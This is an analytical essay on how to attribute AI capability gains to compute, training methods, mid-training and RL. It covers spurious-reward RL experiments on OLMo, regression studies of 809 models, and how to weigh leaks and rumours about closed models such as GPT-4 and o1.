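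Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, RL with correct rewards added 0.4 points on average. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model still scored only 2.5% before RL, but the same RL added 79.5 points. A score taken before RL can therefore be a poor predictor of how much RL will add. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before RL reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

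Random rewards added only 4.3 points to OLMo 2's score at the end of pretraining. The model then went through mid-training, a late phase that uses more specialised data. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.1% of what the model had already been trained on, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, with four of the eight runs producing most of the gain. The effect was erratic. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

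The later checkpoint might have gained more only because it wrote better answers for the coin toss to reward. To check, Mao and colleagues saved the answers and random rewards from each checkpoint and trained both checkpoints on both sets. These are the average gains in points, over 16 runs each:

| Source of the answers | End-of-pretraining model learns | Mid-training model learns |
|---|---|---|
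| **End-of-pretraining model** | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| **Mid-training model** | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The mid-training model gained more from the same answers and rewards, so part of the difference comes from the model being trained. Better answers also helped, and helped the later model most.

In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Training with random rewards then raised a later checkpoint's score from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random questions and rewards, so the training probably brought out a way of answering that the model had already learned.

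These experiments show how an outsider could credit the wrong training stage. If a company improves its mid-training data and leaves its RL unchanged, much of the gain may appear only after RL, so comparing scores from before and after RL would make RL look responsible. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 technical report, lists late-stage training data among the model's main innovations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also cites an experiment in which extra training on good mathematical text improved Llama models both before and after RL.

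Outsiders can examine more of the newer OLMo 3, for which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released every stage, checkpoint and data point. The release includes five 7-billion-parameter RL-Zero versions, trained for mathematics, code, instruction following, general tasks and a mixture of these. Testing each version on the others' subjects would show how far training on mathematics carries over to programming, and companies rarely disclose this about their own models.

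Mao and colleagues repeated their test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Correct rewards again became effective before random ones, but random rewards didn't produce large gains until later in mid-training than in OLMo 2. In the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, random rewards produced no large gains at any checkpoint tested. The order in which the rewards become effective seems more consistent across models than the timing.

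### Carrying a result over to a closed model

An outsider who wants to use an experiment on an open model to explain a closed model's gain should ask five questions about the experiment. A result that does badly on one of them may still show that an explanation is possible, but it can't show how many points of the gain that explanation accounts for.

1. How far apart are the two models in scale? A result at one size can't show whether the effect grows or shrinks, so look for several sizes and count the factors of ten between the largest and the closed model. A ranking may survive the jump when the size of the gain doesn't. *DataDecide* (2025) tests this for pretraining data by checking how often small models pick the dataset that wins at 1 billion parameters.

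2. Is the starting model similar? Most open RL experiments begin with a base model, while a company often starts from one that has already had a lot of RL. When Shao and colleagues trained models of that second kind, nearly all the rewards gave minimal improvements. A gain of 20 points on a base model is therefore a poor estimate for the next version of a frontier model.

3. Does the new data overlap with the test, or with data the company already has? Overlap with the test inflates the gain in the experiment, while overlap with the company's existing data shrinks the gain it can expect. A company that has filtered its web text well for years can't gain another factor of 12 by replacing OpenWebText.

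4. How much effort went into the baseline? Gundlach and colleagues first gave their LSTM a setting called dropout that older papers recommended. Turning it off cut the loss from 6.5 to 5.9, which on their fitted curve is worth about eight times the compute. That is as large as the transformer's whole measured advantage at 10^15 FLOP. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported scores for the starting models well below the official or standardised ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when properly tested. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but a method that improves reasoning should at least beat a better prompt.

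5. Has anyone else found the same effect? Gundlach and colleagues report that papers introducing a method usually claim larger gains than later comparisons find. Even independent estimates vary. For the newer position encoding, they found a gain of 44%, while two other groups found 70% and 10–30%. Replication should also cover other model families. Shao and colleagues tried two recently published RL methods on a wider range of models, and both worked consistently on Qwen but often failed elsewhere.

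## Splitting progress into compute and methods with statistics

Nobody outside the companies can afford controlled experiments at the size of a frontier model, but many large models have public scores. Statistical studies fit an equation that predicts a model's score from its training compute, release date and developer, then use it to divide a gain among those factors. Mertens and colleagues used this method in February 2026 and concluded that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Ten months later, Kaplan credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Much of the disagreement comes from the study's inputs and the period it covers.

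### One equation for 809 models

The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The method has four steps:

1. Correct each MMLU-Pro score for random guessing and convert it to log-odds.
2. Calculate each model's compute with the usual formula, and take its logarithm to base 10.
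3. Label each model with one of three release periods and with its developer. Ten large developers have their own labels, and the others share three.
4. Find the values that make this equation fit the scores best:

**log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model**

The model term is whatever the rest of the equation doesn't explain. It is positive when a model scores higher than expected from its compute, date and developer.

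Since ten times the compute adds 0.79, any other effect can be converted into compute by dividing it by 0.79, which gives the number of tenfold increases that would have done the same:

**compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)**

The latest period, for example, has an effect of 0.692 relative to the earliest. Dividing by the unrounded slope of 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5. A developer in early 2023 therefore needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. The other terms convert in the same way:

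| Comparison | Effect in log-odds | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Latest period with earliest | 0.69 | 7.5 |
| Microsoft with small developers | 1.41 | 60 |
| OpenAI with small developers | 0.81 | 10 |
| DeepSeek with small developers | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| A developer's efficient models (90th percentile) with its inefficient ones (10th) | 1.27 | 41 |

These factors are much less certain than they look, because the slope is in the exponent. The slope's standard error is 0.19, and moving the slope to either end of its 95% range changes the factor of 7.5 to about 4 or 47. OpenAI's effect has a standard error of 0.69, so we can't tell from the data whether OpenAI has any advantage over small developers. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI.

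The period effects are also odd. The middle period, which ends in June 2024, has an effect of 0.70, about the same as the last period's. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the whole 7.5-fold gain came between the first two periods and that shared methods then stopped improving.

Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores among the 809 models, by a Shapley split. The model term accounts for another 47%, which the study's measures of compute, date and developer don't explain.

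### What the 80 to 90% refers to

For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compare the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or about 2.5 in log-odds, while compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP:

| Component | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
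| Model | −1.3 |

By this calculation, compute accounts for more than 100% of the gain. The 80–90% figure is instead the share of each model's score that comes from compute, which is 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. This share depends on where one starts counting compute, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The study's coefficients reproduce both percentages if counting starts at about 10^18 FLOP, but starting at 10^21 would make them 62% and 84%. To explain a gain, one should therefore use the contributions in the table and ignore the 80–90%.

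The three terms other than compute add up to −0.3, which implies that OpenAI got less out of each operation in 2025 than Meta did in 2023. GPT-4.5 was a very large model and may have run into diminishing returns, but the sum could also be negative because the study overestimated GPT-4.5's compute.

### The guesses behind the frontier result

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's compute. The study's figure, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, relies on guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model. It is 40 times the ceiling that Kaplan gave for most of 2026's Claude models, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

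The slope matters as much as the guess. When Mertens and colleagues split the large developers' models by compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger. GPT-4.5 belongs to the larger half, so 0.47 is arguably the right slope for it. Combining the two slopes with three values for GPT-4.5's compute gives these shares of the gain for compute:

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Slope of 0.79 | Slope of 0.47 |
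|---|---|---|
| **4 × 10^27 FLOP** | 115% | 68% |
| **4 × 10^26 FLOP** | 84% | 50% |
| **10^26 FLOP** | 65% | 39% |

This calculation is rough because correcting the compute figures would also change the slopes. The 0.47 could be too low, since random errors in the compute figures flatten the slope and the guessed figures are mostly for large models. Even so, data from the same 809 models are compatible with compute explaining anywhere from well under half of the gain to all of it.

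Mertens and colleagues anticipated the worry about guesses and repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%, and they report that compute was still the largest contributor, at +1.5. (The table for this check contains a mistake. Its components add up to 1.2 and the printed total is 2.5, while the two scores imply 1.8.)

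More seriously, the check overstates DeepSeek V3's training compute by a factor of 18. It gives 10^25.8 FLOP. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the formula gives that figure only if one counts all 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 10^24.5.

With the corrected figure, compute rose only about fourfold between Llama 2 and DeepSeek V3. At the study's slope, that adds 0.47 to the log-odds, which is a quarter of the gain rather than most of it. The rest is equivalent to a 55-fold improvement in efficiency in 17 months. Two models are far too few to establish a rate, but the check no longer supports the conclusion that compute dominates. The same error may explain why DeepSeek, which has a reputation for efficiency, is estimated to be only 2.3 times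 as efficient as small developers. If the guesses for closed models also count every parameter, the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high as well.

### What ends up in the developer effects

Mertens and colleagues call the developer effects "secret sauce", meaning methods a company keeps to itself. But a developer effect includes anything that makes a company's models score higher than their listed compute predicts, whether or not it is a better method.

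Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest effects. Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from synthetic text and were among the models that scored lower on GSM1k's fresh questions than on GSM8K. Training aimed at benchmark-style questions would raise Microsoft's effect. Training on text written by larger models would also raise it, because Phi's compute total excludes the compute used for those models.

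Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how large this omission can be. The study uses it to measure how much compute a modest score requires. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% in 2023 with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Minitron later scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the compute. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and using distillation to retrain the smaller model, and the 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. With that included, Minitron took almost six times as much compute as Flan-UL2.

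Neither way of counting is wrong, because a company can make a good small model for very little money, but only if it already has a large one.

The model term includes most of the effect of post-training. Of the models on the leaderboard, 770 are versions of 211 base models, and the study usually gives each version its base model's compute. When it does, two versions that differ only in fine-tuning have the same compute, and the difference between their scores becomes part of the 41-fold spread.

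Mertens and colleagues also leave out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lack data on the models' test-time compute. When they added these models back, compute's share of the frontier gain fell but remained the largest. Excluding them is a sensible way to study pretraining, but it means the headline result provides little evidence about the kind of training that raised OpenAI's scores from GPT-4o to o3.

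### How fast methods improve each year

A 7.5-fold gain between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last equals about 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the usual reference figure, from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining fell threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. With newer data, the 95% range for this estimate runs from 1.5 to 64.

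Some of the estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress describes an objection to this assumption from the researcher Parker Whitfill. If the companies with the best methods can also afford the most compute, an equation that ignores differences between companies will attribute gains from methods to compute, and so underestimate progress in methods. If companies with good methods and little compute enter the data late, it will overestimate that progress. The post's writer, who had made this assumption in an earlier paper, calls the objection potentially devastating, since true growth could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. An estimated threefold yearly gain would then really be about 13% a year.

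Including a term for each developer, as in the study by Mertens and colleagues, partly addresses this objection. But these terms treat each company's lead as constant over the whole period, so a company that improves faster than its rivals still distorts the result.

Another difficulty is that compute and methods both improve over time, so a regression can't easily separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by looking at families of models that one company made with the same recipe in different sizes. Within a family only the compute varies, which gives a cleaner estimate of what compute is worth. They then calculate

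**yearly efficiency gain = exp(Δb / k)**

Here k is how much a model's capability rises when the natural logarithm of its compute rises by 1, and Δb is how much capability rises each year at fixed compute. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the gain is about sixfold per year.

Only three families had enough data, and all of them were Meta's Llama models. Llama 1 and 2 gave yearly gains of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gave 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why it is so different. Its k is lower, so extra compute appears to help less and better methods have to explain more of the progress. The slope of 0.47 has the same effect in the study by Mertens and colleagues. In both studies, the split between compute and methods depends mainly on how much extra compute helps at a large scale, which is what outsiders know least about.

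Ho and colleagues also give the figures needed to split frontier progress between compute and methods. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have happened with no increase in compute. Methods therefore account for a little over half of the improvement. The 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, which puts the share between about 20% and 90%.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of several score levels on an index of benchmarks, the post identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them, whose slope shows how fast the required compute is falling. The median line implies that the required compute falls by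 a factor of 16 each year, and a weighted average of the lines implies a factor of about 60.

Critics objected that the sample included Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the line starts from an inefficient model, the next model to match it will look like a breakthrough. Removing both models reduced the average from about 60 to 44 but left the median at 16, so their inclusion explains only part of the high result. The wide disagreement between the lines is a bigger worry, with slopes ranging from 1.2 times a year to over 19,000. Epoch AI illustrates how such numbers arise with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 5^12 times a year, or about 244 million times.

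Newer models have also had more training aimed at benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to test time, where the method doesn't count it. The post's forecast is 20 times a year, which is lower than its average, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 |
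| Ho and colleagues | Models with the highest capability | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods for their compute | 9 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Least compute needed to match an existing score | 16–60 |

The estimates rise down the table partly because they shift from setting new scores to matching existing ones. Matching is easier, not least because a company that is catching up can distil the model it wants to match. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level but doesn't make higher levels reachable on the same compute. The lower figures are therefore better for explaining a record-breaking model's gain, and the higher ones for explaining the gain of a model that matches an existing score with little compute.

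All of these rates may overstate the pace of invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post by a writer who reports having no experience training language models, argues that the usual methods count the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales as new progress.

The post also estimates what produced one specific saving. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now trains a model of similar ability for $73, about 600 times less. The estimate is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from making better use of the chips, and 8 from better data. Excluding hardware, the factors multiply to 100, or about 1.9 times a year over seven years. This split is guesswork, but it agrees with Patel and Han, who found larger gains from data than from model design.

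Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Figures like this may count some improvements twice, according to the post. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, even though the engineers only made the new chips as productive as the old ones had been. Multiplying that gain by the growth in compute would count the same improvement twice.

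### Can Kaplan and the regression both be right?

On a logarithmic scale, if the gains from compute and methods are independent,

**methods' share = log(M) / [log(M) + log(C)]**

M is the factor by which efficiency grows in a year, and C is the factor by which training compute grows. The slope cancels out, because it applies to both. The share then depends only on which factor is larger:

| Yearly growth in compute | Methods' share if efficiency grows 3.5 times a year | Methods' share if it grows 10 times a year |
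|---|---|---|
| **200 times** | 19% | 30% |
| **4 times** | 47% | 62% |
| **2 times** | 64% | 77% |

The first row shows the case that Mertens and colleagues describe. In their data, compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold between July 2023 and February 2025, or about 200-fold a year. With their efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year, methods account for 19% of progress and compute for 81%.

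No company increased its training compute at anything like that rate. The figure of 5,000 comes from comparing a medium-sized open model with what was probably the largest closed one, whose compute is a guess. The comparison doesn't start from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 and which was much stronger than Llama 2. With a more realistic growth rate, the same equation attributes about half of the progress or more to methods.

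The lower rows are probably closer to conditions in 2026. Epoch AI observed early in the year that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has since similarly credited much of the company's recent gains to more efficient training, which lets models do better with the same compute or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. If compute stayed flat, the whole gain would be attributed to methods, however slowly they were improving.

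The period the study covers therefore explains much of the conflict. Its data ends in March 2025, before RL had become a large part of most companies' training. Cotra and Denain date the bend in OpenAI's loss curve to February 2026, so a slope estimated from earlier years may no longer hold even for pretraining.

The estimated split between compute and methods also depends on the benchmark. MMLU-Pro tests a lot of factual knowledge, and Li found that how much of it a model holds for its size has barely improved in years, so we would expect compute to matter more on this test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of difficult maths problems, the shared efficiency gain rose from 7.5 to 11, and compute's share for the later frontier model fell from 88% to 73%. Anthropic's AECI combines many benchmarks, so gains on it may depend more on methods than gains on MMLU-Pro do.

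Definitions matter as well, because someone has to decide who gets the credit when a method works better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company probably measures its own progress, using invented numbers:

1. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and new methods.
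2. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model.
3. It divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 and reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3.

If the company had instead tested the new methods on the old budget of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5. The new model is worth ten times the old model's compute. Extra compute contributes a factor of 3, methods at the old scale 2.5, and the interaction between them 1.33. Methods get 52% of the credit if they include the interaction and 40% if they don't. A company that credits the interaction to methods can therefore truthfully report that methods contributed more than compute, while an outsider who credits it to compute finds the opposite.

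Mertens and colleagues looked for an interaction of this kind by letting the value of compute vary between periods. Each tenfold increase in compute was worth 0.13 and 0.16 more in the two later periods, but the standard errors were larger than these differences. Their data are too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect as large as the one in Davidson's example.

The differences in period, benchmark and definition, together with the faulty compute figures, are enough to resolve the contradiction, so the study isn't good evidence against Kaplan's account of 2026. Kaplan could still be wrong, and checking the claim would require the compute and scores of successive Claude models, and the scores that older methods would have reached with the newer compute budgets.

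Part of the disagreement would remain even then. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but the regression includes only the compute used for final training, so the gain from a new method counts entirely as better methods, even if finding it took thousands of trial runs. Whether to credit the discovery to the researchers or to the compute depends on how Anthropic does its research, and inside access may not settle it. METR saw much of the relevant evidence when it assessed Anthropic, and reported that a good deal of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were still unsure how to put it together.

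## Weighing company statements, leaks and rumours

Much of what outsiders believe about closed models comes from interviews with executives, staff posts on social media, unnamed informants and anonymous accounts. Even statistical studies depend on such claims. For example, Mertens and colleagues took GPT-4.5's compute from a website's guess. Some of these claims are true and useful. Others are repeated in so many articles that people treat them as common knowledge, although nobody has added any evidence since the first article.

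### A Microsoft paper and the size of ChatGPT

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) described a small Microsoft model for writing code and compared it with larger ones. One table listed ChatGPT with 20 billion parameters. OpenAI had never disclosed ChatGPT's size, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so many readers took the number for a leak. The leak looked credible because Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres.

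The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* put the word "leak" in quotation marks but still used the reported model size, a single entry in a table, as evidence about what makes models better. It argued that OpenAI had presumably distilled and compressed GPT-3, and that the result showed data and training probably matter more than size.

The researchers withdrew the paper four days after posting it. They explained in their notice that they had no direct knowledge of ChatGPT's size and had relied on a single Forbes article from February 2023. That article appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheap model that most people associated with the figure. The Korean blogger xdots (2023) noticed that the copy on Microsoft's site now gave the size as "Unknown".

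The 20 billion figure could still be right. OpenAI has not published the real number, and ChatGPT's low price fits a model much smaller than GPT-3. But the paper adds no evidence beyond the Forbes article. Readers had assumed that these researchers had access to OpenAI's models because Microsoft did.

### Why five copies count as one

Suppose an outsider gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new probability. It uses odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

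**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio here is 3. This raises the odds that the claim is true from 0.25 (a probability of 20%) to 0.75 (43%), so the claim is still probably false.

Now suppose five outlets carry the report. An outsider who treats them as independent multiplies by 3 five times and gets odds of 0.25 × 3^5 = 60.75, or 98%. But if four of the outlets copied the first, they would have printed the same thing whether or not the claim was true. Their likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 43%. (Two sources that really are independent would raise it to 69%.)

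If the original report's source turns out to have been guessing, the report's ratio also falls to 1, and the probability returns to 20% rather than to zero. A retraction of this kind should affect belief in the ChatGPT figure in the same way.

### The size of GPT-4

OpenAI's launch report for GPT-4 gave no size either, and other people soon supplied one. CMSWire's *GPT-4 Is Here, Microsoft Gives Its AI Ethics Team the Boot* attributed a figure of 10 trillion parameters to OpenAI and described this as more than 10 times the size of GPT-3, though it would be 57 times. By late April 2023, the rumoured size was about 1 trillion parameters, according to Romero's *Size Doesn't Matter* (2023).

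In June the engineer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. In July SemiAnalysis, a newsletter and research firm that covers chips and AI, published a more detailed account, which said the model had sixteen parts of about 111 billion parameters each. The two totals are almost the same, at 1.76 and 1.78 trillion. Two informants may have known the total and one of them had the structure wrong, or both accounts may come from one person. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

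SemiAnalysis gave enough detail for a consistency check. By its account, GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The training took about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips and 90 to 100 days, figures that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* repeats. Both standard ways of estimating compute give the same answer:

- From the parameters: 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
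- From the chips: 25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 34% utilisation = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Carelessly invented figures would usually fail this check, but anyone who knows the two formulas can produce figures that pass it. All the inputs also come from one leak.

The leaked size gained better support in March 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a public talk that OpenAI's best model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. He may have known this because Nvidia sold OpenAI its chips, or he may have read the leak. The leaked size is probably right, but OpenAI has not published a figure to confirm it.

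Rumoured parameter counts can easily appear better supported than they are. GPT-4 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder, and its rumoured 280 billion active parameters are 14 times the 20 billion rumoured for GPT-3.5. The similar ratios do little to support either rumour, because price is a poor guide to size and nobody had a good source for the 20 billion figure.

People then reasoned from the rumours. In a thread on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Thane Ruthenis compared the supposed $100 million cost of training GPT-4 with the $5.5 million reported for DeepSeek-V3. Ruthenis found it very surprising that models of about the same ability could differ so much in cost, and suggested several explanations, including that DeepSeek had trained on GPT-4's outputs or that the gains from pretraining level off at around GPT-4's ability.

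Someone replied in the thread that the coincidence partly reflects which models get attention, since nobody would be discussing DeepSeek's model if it had been much worse. They added that newer chips and a shorter number format account for most of the difference in cost, which leaves a factor of about 3 to explain instead of about 20. That calculation still relied on a leaked figure for GPT-4's compute.

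### Q* and what o1 confirmed

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters and The Information reported on an OpenAI project called Q*. Reuters' unnamed sources said that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, and that Q* could solve some maths problems at the level of grade-school pupils. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, so the excitement came from what the researchers reportedly expected the result to lead to, rather than from the result itself.

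Outsiders soon tried to work out the method from the name. A popular guess was that it combined Q-learning, an old RL method, with A*, an old search method.

After returning as OpenAI's CEO, Altman called the reports an unfortunate leak, which more or less confirmed that the project existed. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, identified o1 as Strawberry. OpenAI said the model had learned through RL to reason at length before answering. SemiAnalysis later said that OpenAI had made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o, and that it improved most in subjects where answers can be verified.

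The reports were right that OpenAI had a promising line of research on mathematical reasoning. Their claim that the discovery helped bring about Altman's dismissal now looks doubtful. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI and found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI stood to benefit from that finding, but nobody has produced good evidence against it.

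The guess about search remains unconfirmed because OpenAI has never fully described how it trained o1. Such search is also not necessary for very large gains in maths, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero later made them through RL without it. Someone who believed the core of the Reuters story in 2023 would have been right to expect better maths scores, but could not have learned from the story what would cause them.

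### A rumour that grew by absorbing the news

In January 2025, after OpenAI had previewed o3 but before it released the model, the writer Gwern argued in a forum comment that problems solved by o1 could serve as training data for o3, and that problems solved by o3 could do the same for its successor. This would explain the rapid gains and the cheerful mood of OpenAI's staff. At the same time, anonymous Twitter accounts that posed as insiders were hinting at a breakthrough, and many people took the hints as confirmation of Gwern's argument.

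Ruthenis traced what happened next:

1. The accounts implied that a newly trained model had surprised and frightened OpenAI's researchers.
2. Gwern's comment went viral. People passing it on turned the suggestion that OpenAI's staff might feel close to superintelligence into a claim that they were close.
3. The press reported on GPT-4b micro, a real OpenAI model for biotechnology.
4. The accounts began to say that their breakthrough concerned health and longevity too, but was much broader.
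5. Brown complained about vague hype and said that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence.
6. Axios reported that several OpenAI staff were telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress.
7. Altman called the hype out of control, and the accounts went quiet.

By the sixth step, a forum comment, several apparent insiders and two news stories all supported the rumour, while one named researcher had denied it. But the apparent insiders had changed their story to match the news, so their agreement with it was not a successful prediction. Ruthenis found no identifiable OpenAI employee who had supported the rumour on Twitter.

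Ruthenis was also slightly inclined to believe that OpenAI had organised the whole episode, though there was little evidence for this. The post's better advice was to keep Gwern's argument, which was plausible on its merits, and discard the supposed confirmation. OpenAI's loss figures have since shown that o3's base model was hardly better than GPT-4o's, so o3's gain did come mostly from later training and longer reasoning. The figures don't show whether that training used o1's solutions.

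### Did OpenAI fail to scale pretraining?

gw's explanation for the bend in OpenAI's loss curve starts from a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, and the source that gw links to for this is a SemiAnalysis newsletter. There, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, wrote that after GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, OpenAI's top researchers had not managed another "successful full-scale pre-training run" whose result the company "broadly deployed" as a new frontier model. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

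SemiAnalysis gave no source for this sentence, which is there to contrast Google's success in training Gemini 3 with OpenAI's difficulties. It appears in an article that praises Google's TPU chips and advertises the firm's research to paying clients. But the firm does seem to have good contacts. By its own account, it told clients in September 2025 that Anthropic would buy at least a million TPUs, and Google and Anthropic confirmed this in October. It is less clear whether people who know about chip orders also know how OpenAI's training runs went.

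The claim lost its qualifications as it spread. The words "successful" and "broadly deployed" do not rule out a large run that finished but disappointed, as GPT-4.5 did. *GPT 4.5* lists the model's price at 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output, and quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, on why the run needed a different software stack from GPT-4's. OpenAI withdrew the model from its service for developers within five months. Taken literally, "failed to scale" is false, because OpenAI did scale up once.

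OpenAI's loss data supports the broader picture, since apart from GPT-4.5 its base models barely improved until 2026. The programming podcast CoRecursive quotes Greg Brockman describing Spud as "a new base, a new pre-train", which also fits a long gap. But he was promoting a release, and his remark does not explain the gap.

There are at least three possible reasons. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a choice made under time pressure. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5, or starting a new pretraining run of several months, would have taken too much time or compute for experiments. OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model and had GPT-5 ready by August 2025. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher whom Transformer quotes, pointed to the years it takes to build data centres with a hundred times GPT-4's compute. In December 2025 The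 Information reported that a new OpenAI pretraining method had run into technical problems, which the company was fixing in a model codenamed Garlic. That report may be independent of SemiAnalysis, although the two could share an informant.

The reason affects gw's argument. If OpenAI was short of chips, its researchers could have kept improving pretraining in small experiments, and a backlog would have built up as gw supposes. If the company chose to focus on RL, fewer people were probably working on pretraining and the backlog would be smaller. And if large runs kept failing, whatever fixed them is one of the causes of the 2026 gain.

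### When a developer explains its own gain

Developers know the most about their models, but even their accurate explanations can be incomplete. OpenAI's o3 scored far lower on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, at its 2025 release than in its December 2024 preview. In the comments on a post by AI Futures Project, one reader cited Brown's explanation that the preview version had trained on more of the benchmark's practice set. Another pointed out that, according to the benchmark's organisers, the released version had used 100 times less test-time compute. Both changes could have lowered the score, and someone who relied only on Brown's explanation would have attributed too much of the drop to training.

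Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its recent progress that seem to disagree. The first is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026. According to the news site Decrypt, Google reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress from using AI, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

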